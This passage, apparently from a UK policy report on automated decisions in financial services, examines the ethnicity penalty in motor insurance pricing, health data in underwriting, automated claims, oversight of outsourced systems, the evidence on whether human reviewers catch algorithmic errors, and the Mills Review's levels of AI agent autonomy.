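Abolishing the attestation has probably done customers little harm so far. The FCA's *Roadmap for retail insurance*, published in July 2025, reported that loyal customers no longer faced the same penalty for renewing, and the manager in charge of pricing still has the duty of responsibility. But a named person no longer has to ask for the evidence by a fixed date. The FCA is also collecting less data. It proposed deleting three returns on pricing practices, and in March 2026 its *Data Decommissioning Instrument 2026* (2026) amended the reporting rules for home and motor prices. If price walking returned in a less obvious form, the FCA would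 depend more on firms to notice it.

### Motor prices and ethnicity

The most serious dispute about automated pricing is over discrimination by proxy, where a model treats an ethnic group worse because it uses information linked to ethnicity, such as postcodes. In 2022 the charity Citizens Advice analysed the car insurance costs of 18,000 people who had come to it for help with debt. On average, people of colour paid £250 a year more than white people, and differences in age, gender and income did not explain the gap.

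The charity also commissioned 649 test quotes, using six invented customers and eight postcodes and keeping most of the customers' details the same. Quotes were at least £280 higher in postcodes where people of colour made up more than half the population. Everyone in those postcodes faced the higher prices, but 26 per cent of people of colour in England lived in such areas, compared with 2 per cent of white people. Citizens Advice found that crime, deprivation, road accidents and population density did not explain the difference, which it called an "ethnicity penalty".

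According to Insurance Times, James Dalton of the Association of British Insurers (ABI) replied that insurers never use ethnicity to set prices. He said prices reflect individual risk and depend on many factors that should not be considered in isolation. In a fuller version of the reply in Insurance Post, the ABI pointed out that the charity had called its own research exploratory, but accepted that the research raised an important public policy question.

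The ABI's first point answers an accusation of direct discrimination, but Citizens Advice was mainly worried about indirect discrimination. The charity's follow-up, *Discriminatory Pricing* (Hann, Lynn and colleagues, 2023), found the same £250 gap among 15,000 clients and argued that insurers are still to blame if they don't collect ethnicity data. This is a sound reading of the Equality Act, under which the insurer would have to justify the higher prices. But neither of the charity's studies included the cost of customers' claims, which is the most obvious justification for higher prices.

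The FCA had that information. Barakov, Barrett and colleagues, in *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*, used 6.1 million policies from insurers with 57 per cent of the market. They matched each postcode to census figures for a local area of about 1,000 to 3,000 residents, and compared prices after adjusting for expected claims costs, the customer's age group, whether the area was urban or rural, and policy features. The last column of the table shows how much of the average price remained unexplained, compared with a hypothetical area where everyone was white.

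| Area | Residents from minority ethnic backgrounds | Average price | Unexplained difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipswich | 6% | £356 | £4 |
| Bradford | 21% | £543 | £13 |
| Bristol | 22% | £515 | £14 |
| West London | 38% | £767 | £24 |
| Luton | 43% | £627 | £28 |

The difference in Luton was almost £300 before adjustment. Adjusting for risk and the other factors removed about nine tenths of it.

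The expected claims cost used in this method is itself the output of an insurer's model, so if the models exaggerate the risk in areas like Luton, adjusting for their predictions hides the bias. Barakov and colleagues checked for this by comparing predicted claims with actual ones. Predictions were higher than actual costs nearly everywhere, but the gap was broadly the same in pounds across most areas. As a proportion of the prediction, it shrank as the minority population rose, whereas it would be expected to grow if insurers were exaggerating the risk in diverse areas. However, the actual cost was missing or zero for 53 per cent of policies, and the researchers could not always tell whether a zero meant that nobody had claimed.

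The study is good evidence that risk explains most of the gap across the market. It cannot rule out bias at any particular insurer, because the market average could hide one firm's biased model. It also compares areas rather than individuals, so it would miss an insurer that treated two neighbours differently. Insurance Post's *Exploring the ethnicity penalty in insurance* describes a BBC Verify test in which quotes were a third higher in some of the English areas with the largest minority populations. BBC Verify took account of crime and accident levels but did not have the insurers' claims data.

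Writing as the FCA's interim director of insurance, Reynolds said in *Motor insurance pricing and local area ethnicity* that the regulator does not know what causes the remaining difference and probably cannot find out. Insurers might be using information missing from the FCA's data, such as motoring convictions, or charging extra where they are less sure of the risk. He concluded that the way to lower prices in these areas is to reduce the cost of claims.

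Citizens Advice has since moved some way towards the FCA's view. In a July 2026 letter to MPs, summarised in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Citizens Advice on consumer finance follow-up* (2026), it accepted that risk largely explained the differences but was disappointed that nobody had explored how to help people who pay more. This complaint is more about affordability than discrimination, and a pricing manager can do little about it. The charity had proposed vouchers for drivers on low incomes, but the government's working groups did not take up the proposal.

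### What a manager can check without ethnicity data

Major motor insurers told the FCA that they neither collect data on customers' ethnicity nor use it in pricing. They can still test for racial bias by using the same public census figures as the FCA. An insurer is also better placed than the FCA's researchers to investigate an unexplained difference in prices, because it knows every factor in its own model and they did not.

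| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compare predicted and actual claims in areas with large and small minority populations | Predictions that exaggerate the risk in some areas | Different treatment of people in the same area |
| Compare prices with predicted claims in those areas | Commercial adjustments that fall more heavily on some areas | Bias inside the predictions |
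| Request quotes for the same driver under different names | Use of names, or of data linked to them | Bias that works through addresses or jobs |
| Remove one factor, such as occupation, and run the model again | How much the factor adds to accuracy and to the gap | Other factors that carry the same information |

Comparing prices with predicted claims can show how much of a price difference is due to risk. Suppose an insurer expects to pay £400 in claims for the average driver in a mostly white area and charges £500, a mark-up of 25 per cent. In a more diverse area it expects to pay £600 and charges £780, a mark-up of 30 per cent. The higher expected claims can justify a price of £750 at the same 25 per cent mark-up, but the other £30 needs another explanation. If it comes from a model that predicts which customers are least likely to shop around, the insurer cannot justify it by risk.

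The blog Burning Cost points out that anyone can link census data to postcodes and run this kind of analysis on an ordinary laptop. The blog has an interest in saying so because it promotes tools, but the FCA has now published a worked example of the method. A pricing manager who has never tried anything similar will find it hard to argue that they took reasonable steps to detect bias.

A manager cannot use these checks to decide how large a gap is acceptable. An insurer that found an unexplained £28 gap could spend months looking for the cause and fail to find it, as the FCA did. It should at least record what it tested, remove any factor that widens the gap without noticeably improving the predictions, and repeat the test when the model changes.

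### Health data and the underwriter

A life insurer must ask about an applicant's health to assess her, so the stricter rules in Article 22B apply to its automated decisions. For example, a 46-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes might apply online for £250,000 of cover. The insurer's program would compare her answers with a table of medical rules. It might accept her at the normal price or a higher one, refuse her, or refer her to an underwriter, who can ask her doctor for a report.

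Only the referral leaves the decision to a person. The other results, including the acceptances, may all be significant decisions. If nobody is meaningfully involved in them, the insurer must meet one of the conditions that the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* sets for using health data.

If the program also uses the applicant's postcode or a record from another company, her explicit consent has to cover that too. She can withdraw it at any time, which is awkward for a contract that may last 25 years.

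The other condition, which suits insurers better, covers decisions that are necessary for a contract, if there is a substantial public interest in using the data. The insurance provision in Schedule 1 of the Data Protection Act 2018 can cover using health data to underwrite a policy or handle a claim. An insurer that relies on it must still show that using the data is necessary for reasons of substantial public interest, and normally needs a written policy on how it handles such data.

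The word "necessary" in Article 22B is open to argument. An insurer has to decide whether to accept an applicant before it can insure her. But underwriters made these decisions by hand for generations, so she could argue that automating them is merely convenient. The wording favours the insurer, because it requires the decision, rather than its automation, to be necessary. However, the article covers only solely automated decisions, so a court could hold that the automation must be necessary too.

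If the insurer meets neither condition, an underwriter must take part before the decision is made. The insurer may also choose to refer a case to an underwriter when its medical rules do not fit, such as when an applicant has two illnesses that affect each other.

The Equality Act gives another reason to involve an underwriter. An insurer may treat a disabled person less favourably only if it relies on information that is relevant to the risk and comes from a reasonable source, and if the treatment is reasonable. A table of medical rules can fail this test if it is too crude. If a travel insurer asks whether someone has ever had depression, its program may charge the same extra amount to a man who took medication for three months in 2017 and to a man who left hospital last week. An underwriter can correct the price for the first man if he complains. Most people in his position will pay or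 go elsewhere instead of complaining, so the manager responsible should change the question.

In 2026, the FCA plans to work with consumer groups, insurers and trade bodies on travel insurance decisions about people with existing mental health conditions, as part of the government's financial inclusion strategy. In a letter summarised in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from the ABI on the Financial Inclusion Strategy evidence session follow-up* (2026), the ABI told MPs that the strategy is meant to make underwriting more transparent, not to fundamentally change risk-based pricing. Greater transparency would help the man with the old prescription by showing him which answer had raised his price.

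### Paying claims without a person

The main rule on claims is ICOBS 8.1 in the FCA's handbook. An insurer must handle claims promptly and fairly, give reasonable help with making a claim, not reject one unreasonably, and pay promptly once it has agreed the settlement terms. Individual customers can sue for losses caused by a breach. The Insurance Act 2015 also makes it a term of every insurance contract that the insurer will pay within a reasonable time.

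Automation can help insurers meet their duty to handle claims promptly. In straight-through payment, a system checks a claim and pays it without involving anyone. If a travel policy pays £50 for a flight delayed by more than five hours, the system needs only the policy, the airline's records and the customer's bank details.

The case for letting software approve claims but not refuse them depends on who suffers from a mistake. Suppose an insurer automatically pays 7,000 small claims a month and 1 per cent of the payments, averaging £200, are wrong. The insurer loses £14,000. Checking every claim by hand at £15 each would cost £105,000 and make every customer wait longer. A wrongful refusal harms the customer, who may have a flooded kitchen and nowhere to cook. Leaving refusals to people is a sensible safeguard, and if they genuinely consider each file, it also takes those refusals outside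 the rules on solely automated decisions.

The safeguard can miss claims that are approved for too little money. When a car is stolen or damaged beyond economic repair, the insurer normally pays its market value. An automated system might look up the price of similar cars and deduct £300 for scratches and wear, whether or not the car had any. It would record every claim as approved, so no refusal would reach staff, but at 20,000 claims a year customers would lose up to £6 million.

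Insurers have underpaid such claims on a large scale. After the FCA intervened, about 270,000 drivers are due compensation, and Reynolds put the total at £200 million, or roughly £740 each. The case shows how a small shortfall can affect many customers, whether people or programs set the valuations. Customers who have just lost their car may accept a low offer because they need to get to work.

A claims manager can check whether an automated system undervalues cars by examining the offers that customers challenged. If 40 per cent of those customers received more after objecting, the original valuations were probably also too low for many who did not object. The manager could then have staff value a random sample of cars independently of the system. An insurer that has staff decide whether to refuse a claim should also have them decide any offer well below the customer's own valuation.

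### When a system suspects fraud

Most insurers also use software to look for signs of fraud, such as a claim made a week after the policy began or a phone number that appears in several other claims. The software usually sends a suspicious claim to an investigator instead of rejecting it.

A fraud score may be a good reason to question a claim, but it does not prove fraud. If a customer makes a fraudulent claim, the Insurance Act lets the insurer refuse to pay any of it and treat the policy as ended from the date of the fraud. An insurer that alleges fraud in court has to prove it, so its investigator needs to know why the system flagged the claim. A risk score of 87 gives the investigator little to check and the customer little to answer. If the system also shows that the same phone number appears in three other claims, the investigator can ask about it, and the customer can explain, perhaps,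 that her brother filled in the forms for the whole family.

Flags also cause delay. A customer whose genuine claim waits six weeks for an investigator has been harmed, even if the insurer eventually pays in full. An insurer should measure how long it holds flagged claims and how many turn out to be genuine. If nearly all are genuine, the manager should consider raising the score at which the system flags a claim, or hiring more investigators. The figures should also cover claims that customers abandoned during an investigation, because an honest customer may give up on a £300 claim and a fraudster may stop replying, and the two look the same in a report.

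### What the FCA's claims reviews found

In July 2025, the FCA published the findings of its review of claims handling in home, travel and motor insurance. It found some good practice in home and travel insurance, but also weaknesses, particularly where insurers had outsourced parts of the process. From a sample of 12 motor insurers, it found that the cost of claims had been the biggest reason for recent price rises.

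The consumer group Which? thought the FCA was doing too little. In September 2025 it made a super-complaint alleging poor claims handling and inappropriate sales practices in home and travel insurance. A super-complaint is a formal complaint about a whole market that the regulator must answer. HFW's *FCA response to Which? super-complaint* reports that in December the FCA acknowledged that complaints and claims acceptance rates showed firms had to do more to comply. The FCA said it would continue its supervisory and enforcement investigations.

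These reviews cover claims handling in general and do not show whether automated handling is better or worse than handling by people. But the weakness in outsourcing matters for automation, because the company that handles an insurer's claims often chooses the software too.

### When another firm runs the system

Insurers often give another company the power to act for them, an arrangement called delegated authority. A specialist intermediary may design a policy, set its price, accept customers and settle claims, while the insurer supplies the money and bears the risk. A customer with a pet or travel policy may never deal directly with the insurer.

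Suppose an intermediary with 30 employees sells 80,000 travel policies for a large insurer and uses its own program to assess claims. Each month it sends the insurer a spreadsheet of policies sold and claims paid. In spring, it changes the program to require a doctor's letter within 14 days and to close any claim where the letter is late. Payments fall, and the insurer sees only that the business has become more profitable.

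The insurer and the intermediary may both answer to the FCA. The intermediary is responsible for its own conduct if the FCA has authorised it, and a firm that sets prices may share the duties under PROD 4. But the insurer must still ensure that claims are handled promptly and fairly, whoever does the work. Its head of claims must answer for the 14-day rule even if someone else wrote it.

| Question | The intermediary | The insurer |
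|---|---|---|
| Who controls the program? | It chooses the program and changes the rules | It can limit this through the contract |
| Who sees refused claims? | It has the full files | It sees only what the contract makes the intermediary report |
| Who gains from a wrongful refusal? | It may earn a bonus on profitable business | It keeps money it should have paid out |
| Who owes the money under the policy? | Normally not the intermediary | The insurer |

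The way the intermediary is paid can make the problem worse. If it receives 20 per cent of any profit on the policies, refusing £500,000 of valid claims would earn it up to £100,000. A manager who tries two versions of the claims program and keeps the more profitable one may unintentionally choose the version that wrongly closes more claims.

The insurer can protect itself by requiring the intermediary to report refused and abandoned claims as well as paid ones, give notice before changing the program, and let the insurer's staff read a random sample of files. It can also require that only its own staff decide whether to refuse large claims. Insurance Post reported that the FCA's October 2026 examples warned about overreliance on AI providers. That warning applies here too, since the intermediary may have bought its program from a company the insurer has never heard of. The FCA is expanding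 its review of outsourced claims during 2026 to cover different kinds of delegated authority and how insurers pay the firms involved.

### What regulators and the industry plan

In its 2026 priorities, the FCA "expects" firms to handle claims fairly and test whether customers get good outcomes, among other things. It "encourages" them, for example, to explore uses of AI and test ideas in its AI Lab, although it adds that they must take responsibility and monitor outcomes closely. An automated claims system is still a way of handling claims, so the stricter expectations apply to it despite the softer wording on AI.

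The FCA also plans to assess how insurers use AI in underwriting, claims and customer service, and what stops them from using it more. The PRA is concerned that an insurer whose model sets premiums too low may run short of money to pay claims. Overcharging is mainly a matter for the FCA. PRA rules require the larger insurers to have an actuarial function, which must give an opinion on the overall underwriting policy. This is a useful check from outside the pricing team, but it concerns whether premiums will cover claims and expenses, not whether each group of customers is treated fairly. The PRA's detailed principles on model risk do not apply to insurers.

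Insurers and consumer groups disagree most about how far prices may depend on factors other than risk. The ABI defends risk-based pricing and attributes higher motor premiums to repair costs, theft and more complex vehicles. Which? has asked Parliament to restrict the use of factors unrelated to risk, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Which? on consumer finance oral evidence follow-up* (2026). Citizens Advice fears that AI will make prices more personalised and widen the gap between the cheapest and most expensive premiums, though it says it has not yet studied insurers' use of AI in detail.

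The government's Motor Insurance Taskforce considered stronger measures in December 2025. Financial Institutions News reports that the taskforce thought the FCA could limit the risk factors firms use or make them publish their pricing models. It also reports that the taskforce would not intervene directly in pricing decisions and did not necessarily think such steps would lower premiums. Publishing whole models would also help competitors and fraudsters more than most drivers. The proposal from Which? is narrower and easier to defend, because it would leave insurers free to charge for the claims they expect. A rule could first require each insurer to report to the FCA how much its commercial adjustments add to premiums for different groups of customers. Insurers already calculate those adjustments for every quote, so a senior manager could check the report before signing it.

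## Whether human reviewers catch the errors of automated systems

Experiments give limited support to the idea that people notice when an automated system is wrong. Reviewers miss many errors and also overrule systems that were right, so adding a reviewer can leave customers with more wrong decisions. Insurers that have staff handle refused claims, and lenders that pay someone to confirm a model's recommendations, rely on these reviewers to notice errors.

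### What UK firms report

The November 2024 Bank of England and FCA survey of 118 financial firms, which the ICO cited in its impact assessment, found that only 2 per cent of the firms' AI uses were fully autonomous. Of the uses that involved some automated decision-making, 24 per cent were semi-autonomous, meaning the system made a range of decisions itself but people were supposed to oversee the critical or ambiguous ones.

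Among firms using AI, 84 per cent had somebody accountable for their overall approach to it, though most firms split accountability between three or more people or bodies. Only 34 per cent said they completely understood the AI they used. Another 46 per cent said they understood it only partially, largely because they had bought some of it from other companies.

On 26 October 2026 the two regulators published a survey of 196 firms, of which 105 answered the detailed questions about AI agents. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 80 per cent of those 105 had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make. In 22 per cent of firms, some agents needed a person's approval for certain actions, and 2 per cent of firms had agents that acted with broad autonomy. The 2024 figure for autonomy was also 2 per cent, but the two are not comparable because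 the earlier one counted uses of AI rather than firms.

Firms still understand systems least when they depend on suppliers for them. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that 77 per cent of respondents had deep knowledge of the systems they built, but only 24 per cent had deep knowledge of those they bought. For bought systems, 81 per cent relied on the supplier's assurances and the contract. The Treasury has now designated four cloud companies, including Amazon Web Services and Microsoft, as critical third parties, but regulators will oversee only the resilience of their services.

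DIGIT also reports that 94 per cent of the firms that completed the full survey had company-wide AI policies, but only about half monitored their systems continuously or reviewed them periodically. Most firms therefore have people and policies in place, but these figures do not show how many mistakes the people find.

### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output even when other evidence suggests it is wrong. For example, a program might flag a £1,800 claim as a duplicate of an earlier one, and the claims handler might reject it without opening the earlier file, which concerns a different car. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) notes that this can happen even when the person keeps the formal authority to decide. Experts are also susceptible. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes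 a study in which dermatologists became less accurate after seeing an AI's wrong answer.

Explaining a system's reasoning to help reviewers catch its errors can have the opposite effect. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), which surveys the research, finds that explanations make people more likely to accept a model's advice whether or not it is correct. The FCA's experiment with consumers had a similar result for errors in an algorithm's logic.

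People also make the opposite error, called algorithm aversion, of rejecting good advice because it came from a machine. Much of the evidence on how often people follow algorithms comes from criminal justice, where risk tools predict whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of this research, reports a 2019 laboratory study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which participants changed their predictions in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. It also covers a study in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70 per cent of the time.

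A person who agrees with a wrong recommendation might have made the same mistake alone, so these percentages do not measure automation bias directly. *From Text to Trust* (2025) therefore includes a group who never saw the AI's recommendations and counts how often they made the same errors. If 35 of 100 people would refuse a good borrower unaided and 50 refuse after a model recommends refusal, the recommendation accounts for 15 of the refusals. A bank needs this kind of comparison to find out whether its model misleads its reviewers.

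### Bankers with fair and discriminatory advice

The experiment closest to lending comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The 705 bankers chose whom to lend to, and the others chose whom to hire.

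The loans used real money. Earlier, 528 members of the public had played a game in which each received the equivalent of €4.30, tripled it by investing it and then decided how much to pay back. The researchers trained models on the results to predict who would repay well. Each banker then saw 12 pairs of these borrowers, with their age, sex, nationality, education, income and interview score, and chose one from each pair. The bankers' pay depended on how much one of their chosen borrowers had returned. In the hiring version, applicants added up numbers, and pay depended on how many sums they got right.

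The researchers randomly divided the professionals into three groups. One group of 460 worked alone, 474 had advice from a "fair" system that ignored sex and nationality, and 477 had advice from a "generic" system that used both, favouring men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told participants which system they had and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

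The warning made no measurable difference, as participants were equally likely to follow either system. They did not follow either closely. Even when the system graded one applicant two grades higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, barely more than chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always taking the advice. The groups with a system earned no more than the group without one.

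The advice still changed who got the loans and jobs. Participants working alone tended to favour women. This tendency disappeared with the fair system, and with the generic system they discriminated against women instead. The generic system also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair system did not remove bias over nationality. Gaudeul and colleagues describe the overall pattern as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, but reviewers can evidently show both, since the professionals rejected much of the systems' useful advice and still adopted some of the prejudice.

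Reviewers in a bank's credit department could do better or worse than the participants in this experiment. The participants saw only the six facts that the system saw, and could not check a payslip or telephone anyone. They also chose between two people, whereas a loan reviewer usually confirms or changes a decision about one. But they knew that the generic system might discriminate, which a bank's staff might not know, and they did not have 300 files to clear by the evening. The results are a strong reason not to rely on individual reviewers to stop discrimination, but weaker evidence about whether reviewers can spot a wrong income figure.

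### Better than people or better than the system

In 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen had participants assess defendants with and without an algorithm's risk score. Later accounts disagree about whether the score made participants more accurate. *Man and machine* reports that it did, though they were still significantly less accurate than the algorithm alone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says it did not. Both report that the score affected racial disparities in the decisions.

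If *Man and machine* is right, a building society whose staff used to decide every mortgage by hand would improve its decisions by giving them a model's score, while a lender whose model already decides alone would make its decisions worse by adding people like those the paper describes. Firms often defend human review by comparing it with the old manual process, but for the second lender the relevant comparison is with the model.

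*Man and machine* also describes a study in which some judges outperformed an algorithm's recommendations. A model predicted these judges' decisions better when it was given additional information, but this was not true for the weaker judges. This suggests that the better judges made good use of facts the algorithm lacked. A loan reviewer is in a similar position when an applicant sends a new employment contract, but she has much less to add if she only rereads the numbers the model used.

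### Sixty errors corrected and 98 created

Careful reviewers can make a good system worse if they reverse more correct decisions than wrong ones. Suppose a lender's model makes 10,000 decisions, of which 200 (2 per cent) are wrong. Reviewers check them all, catch 30 per cent of the errors and wrongly reverse 1 per cent of the 9,800 correct decisions. They correct 60 errors but create 98 new ones, so the lender ends up with 238 wrong decisions instead of 200.

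The reviewers in this example are 30 times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a right one, but the model makes 49 right decisions for every wrong one, so review increases the number of errors. In general, if *e* is the system's error rate, *c* the share of errors that reviewers catch and *r* the share of correct decisions they reverse, review reduces the number of errors only when *c*/*r* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*. The table shows the effect of changing these rates.

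| System's error rate | Errors caught | Correct decisions reversed | Errors corrected | Errors created | Wrong decisions before and after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 30% | 1% | 60 | 98 | 200 → 238 |
| 2% | 60% | 1% | 120 | 98 | 200 → 178 |
| 2% | 30% | 0.5% | 60 | 49 | 200 → 189 |
| 5% | 30% | 1% | 150 | 95 | 500 → 445 |
| 1% | 30% | 1% | 30 | 99 | 100 → 169 |

The same reviewers help when the system is wrong 5 per cent of the time but do harm when it is wrong 1 per cent of the time, with the change coming at an error rate of about 3.2 per cent. If a lender improves its model but keeps the same review process, its reviewers could therefore start to introduce more errors than they correct, even if they are as careful as before.

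The lender can do better by choosing which decisions people review. If it can identify 1,000 doubtful cases that contain half of the 200 errors, reviewers with the original rates would correct 30 errors and create nine. That leaves 179 wrong decisions, almost as few as doubling the catch rate across all 10,000 cases would leave, and people review only a tenth as many cases. With more time for each file, they might also catch more errors. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, similarly concludes from a case study of credit lending that human judgement is indispensable, particularly in ambiguous cases.

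Sending doubtful decisions to a reviewer catches only the errors that look doubtful. When the invented lender's income program misread weekly wages, its credit model would have scored few of the resulting refusals as borderline, so few would have reached a reviewer. Even then, the reviewer would have needed a payslip to see the mistake. How many errors reviewers catch depends heavily on what they can see, and a single catch rate does not show this. The lender should add a random sample of clear-cut decisions to the doubtful ones and give the reviewer some evidence that did not pass through the model.

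Counting errors also treats them all as equally serious. Suppose the 10,000 decisions are refusals of insurance claims averaging £400. The reviewers then pay £24,000 to 60 customers who were owed it and £39,200 to 98 who were not. The insurer ends up with more wrong decisions than before, but it can bear an undeserved payment more easily than a family can bear an unpaid claim. Review is worthwhile here if correcting a wrongful refusal matters at least 1.63 times as much as avoiding a wrongful payment. This justification for review no longer holds when staff also review approvals, because some of their mistakes will then harm customers.

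### How a firm could measure its reviewers

A reviewer who changed 158 of 10,000 decisions would look conscientious and might meet the ICO's criteria for meaningful human involvement. Those criteria do not measure accuracy, so a firm has to measure it separately.

The lender can begin with the 158 reversals, which an experienced colleague could reread in a few days. If only 60 were justified, the reviewers would need clearer rules on when to overrule the model. Missed errors are harder to count because nobody has marked them. The lender could add 200 test files with known mistakes to the queue over several months. If the reviewers caught 60 of them, their true catch rate for mistakes of that kind would probably lie between about 24 and 36 per cent. The test files should include several kinds of mistake, and the lender must ensure they do not lead to decisions about real customers.

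The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed after the experiment said they lacked feedback on whether they or the system had been right, and asked for more guidance on when to override the system. They also saw their role as representing their employer, and put its interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), which summarises the research, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, and monitoring the results continuously.

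The order in which reviewers see information may also matter. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* mentions designs that prompt people to think before they accept a recommendation. A lender could hide the model's answer until the reviewer has recorded her own, which would also give the lender the comparison needed to detect automation bias. This takes longer, so it suits a workload of 60 difficult files a day better than one of 300 routine files.

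### Green's argument that oversight legitimises bad systems

Ben Green, who had run the 2019 experiment with Chen, used the evidence against reviewers to criticise the law. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people cannot do most of what these policies ask of them. Worse, in his view, requiring oversight makes flawed systems seem acceptable, because an agency can answer objections to an inaccurate or unfair algorithm by promising that an official will make the final decision, even though the official will rarely correct it. Green proposed that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it at all and produce evidence that its form of oversight works. He also proposed that the public should be able to review both the justification and the evidence.

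Green wrote about governments, but a bank can make the same promise about a credit model. According to Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services*, a global survey of regulators, firms and vendors described "traditional manual oversight" as unsuited to AI in finance, because errors become harder to detect as decisions become more automated.

There are good replies to Green. Besides catching a model's errors, a reviewer can hear a customer's explanation and act on a document the system never received. Demanding proof before a firm introduces a system could also preserve an untested manual process that may be worse. Even a small chance that somebody will notice a mistake is worth something to a customer who would otherwise have none.

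However, these replies support particular kinds of review rather than a general rule requiring human involvement. The customer who sends a new document benefits from a review after the decision, which data protection law already gives her. The argument about untested manual processes supports testing people and systems to the same standard. The small chance of correction helps customers overall only if reviewers remove more errors than they create.

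Part of Green's criticism no longer applies in the UK, because the law now lets firms automate most decisions openly. The rest still applies where a firm avoids the safeguards for automated decisions by citing a human reviewer, or must involve one because the decision uses health data. In those cases the firm has to show that a person took a meaningful part in the decision, but not that the person improved it. Requiring evidence of improvement, as Green does, would add little extra work, since a lender could provide it by using test files and checking its reversals.

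### Elish's argument that the nearest human takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the blame falls on the nearest human operator, who had little control over it, and the system's reputation survives. She compared the operator to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. One of her examples was Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly by hand in conditions for which they had little practice. Elish argued that accounts of the crash focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on the automation that had left them unprepared.

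A loan reviewer who has 90 seconds for each file and puts her name to 6,000 decisions a month could easily end up in the same position. If a newspaper reports that the lender refused a nurse because of another woman's debts, the records will show that the reviewer confirmed the refusal, but not that she had no time to open the credit file.

Elish's critics can fairly say that the nearest human is sometimes at fault. A reviewer who has ten minutes, a complete file and the power to change the result, but approves everything so that she can go home early, deserves some of the blame. Excusing her would also remove one of her reasons to pay attention. This supports matching blame to control, which Elish would accept. A hurried reviewer does not meet a similar condition that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls tracing, which is that it should be possible to trace what a system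 does to a human who understood it and could influence it.

The lending director fits it much better. The director decides how many reviewers to hire, how many files they must clear, what appears on their screens and whether they lose their bonus for disagreeing with the model. The duty of responsibility applies to the director and not to the reviewer, so the senior managers regime directs the regulator's attention to the person who set the conditions rather than the nearest human. Officials seem to prefer this approach. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body, had suggested it was more important to retain overall accountability. In the Citigroup case, the regulators likewise fined the company and not the trader.

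This answers Elish only with respect to the regulator. The lender can still dismiss the reviewer, and the basic conduct rules still bind her. Employing a reviewer may also protect the director, because it looks like a reasonable step to prevent bad decisions. If the FCA accepts this as evidence of good control, the regime will encourage the kind of review that Elish and Green both criticise. The FCA could prevent this by asking the director for the share of errors the reviewers catch, their rate of mistaken reversals and the reasons for their workload, since a director who has never asked for those figures has little basis for relying on the reviewers.

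Senior managers can also become crumple zones, taking the blame for failures they had little power to prevent, when a supplier controls the system. Carlos Abarca of TSB is not a clear example, because he could have demanded better evidence before the migration. An executive at a small lender would have a stronger complaint if a supplier changed a model overnight without telling anyone. The regulator would have to prove its case against that executive, which gives some protection, but the public may blame whoever the lender chooses to name without needing proof.

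## AI agents that act without case-by-case approval

An AI agent can carry out a whole task, such as opening a savings account and moving money into it, without a person approving each step. Because no one reviews each decision, the people in charge have to set the agent's limits beforehand and monitor the results. British banks were ahead of European rivals in trialling agents for customer-facing tasks, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025), and NatWest was testing the technology to investigate complaints. Customers have also begun to use their own agents, so a bank may receive instructions from software it did not choose and cannot inspect.

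### The Mills Review

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, to lead a review of how AI could transform retail financial services by 2030 and beyond. He reported in July 2026, after receiving 140 written submissions, surveying consumers, running focus groups and meeting firms, academics and other regulators. One in five UK adults was open to letting AI make decisions for them, and about 26 per cent trusted general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice. Few of them realised that the usual routes to redress would not apply.

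Mills expects firms to give agents more freedom, partly because the technology is improving fast. He cites research on the length of software tasks that the leading models can complete alone, measured by the time a person would need. That length rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. But the researchers counted a model as able to complete a task if it succeeded about half the time, a success rate too low for any bank to let an agent move money.

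Mills helped build the framework, including the Consumer Duty, and assessed it for the board of the regulator that runs it. His conclusion that the framework remains sound is therefore weaker evidence than his account of where it may fail.

### One task at five levels

Mills describes five levels of autonomy and names each after the role left to the human, drawing on *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a 2025 paper by Feng and colleagues. Suppose a customer keeps £20,000 in an account that pays 1 per cent when others pay 4 per cent, which costs her £600 a year.

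| Level and human role | What the AI does | What the customer does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Explains the terms of her present account when she asks | Finds a better account and moves the money |
| 2. Collaborator | Compares accounts with her and drops those she rules out | Chooses an account and moves the money |
| 3. Consultant | Draws up a plan to move £15,000 and keep £5,000 within easy reach | States her preferences and decides whether to follow the plan |
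| 4. Approver | Fills in the application and prepares the transfer | Approves or rejects it |
| 5. Observer | Moves up to £15,000 whenever another account pays at least half a percentage point more | Reads a record of the transfers afterwards |

Mills is inconsistent about level 3. In his summary, the AI recommends and the human decides, but in his chart of the levels, the AI leads and the human gives guidance. His finding that the senior managers regime still works well at this level is easier to believe if a person makes the decision.

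The human in the table is the customer. If her bank supplies the agent, then at level 4 she approves her own transfer but nobody at the bank does, so the senior manager responsible for the agent is already an observer.

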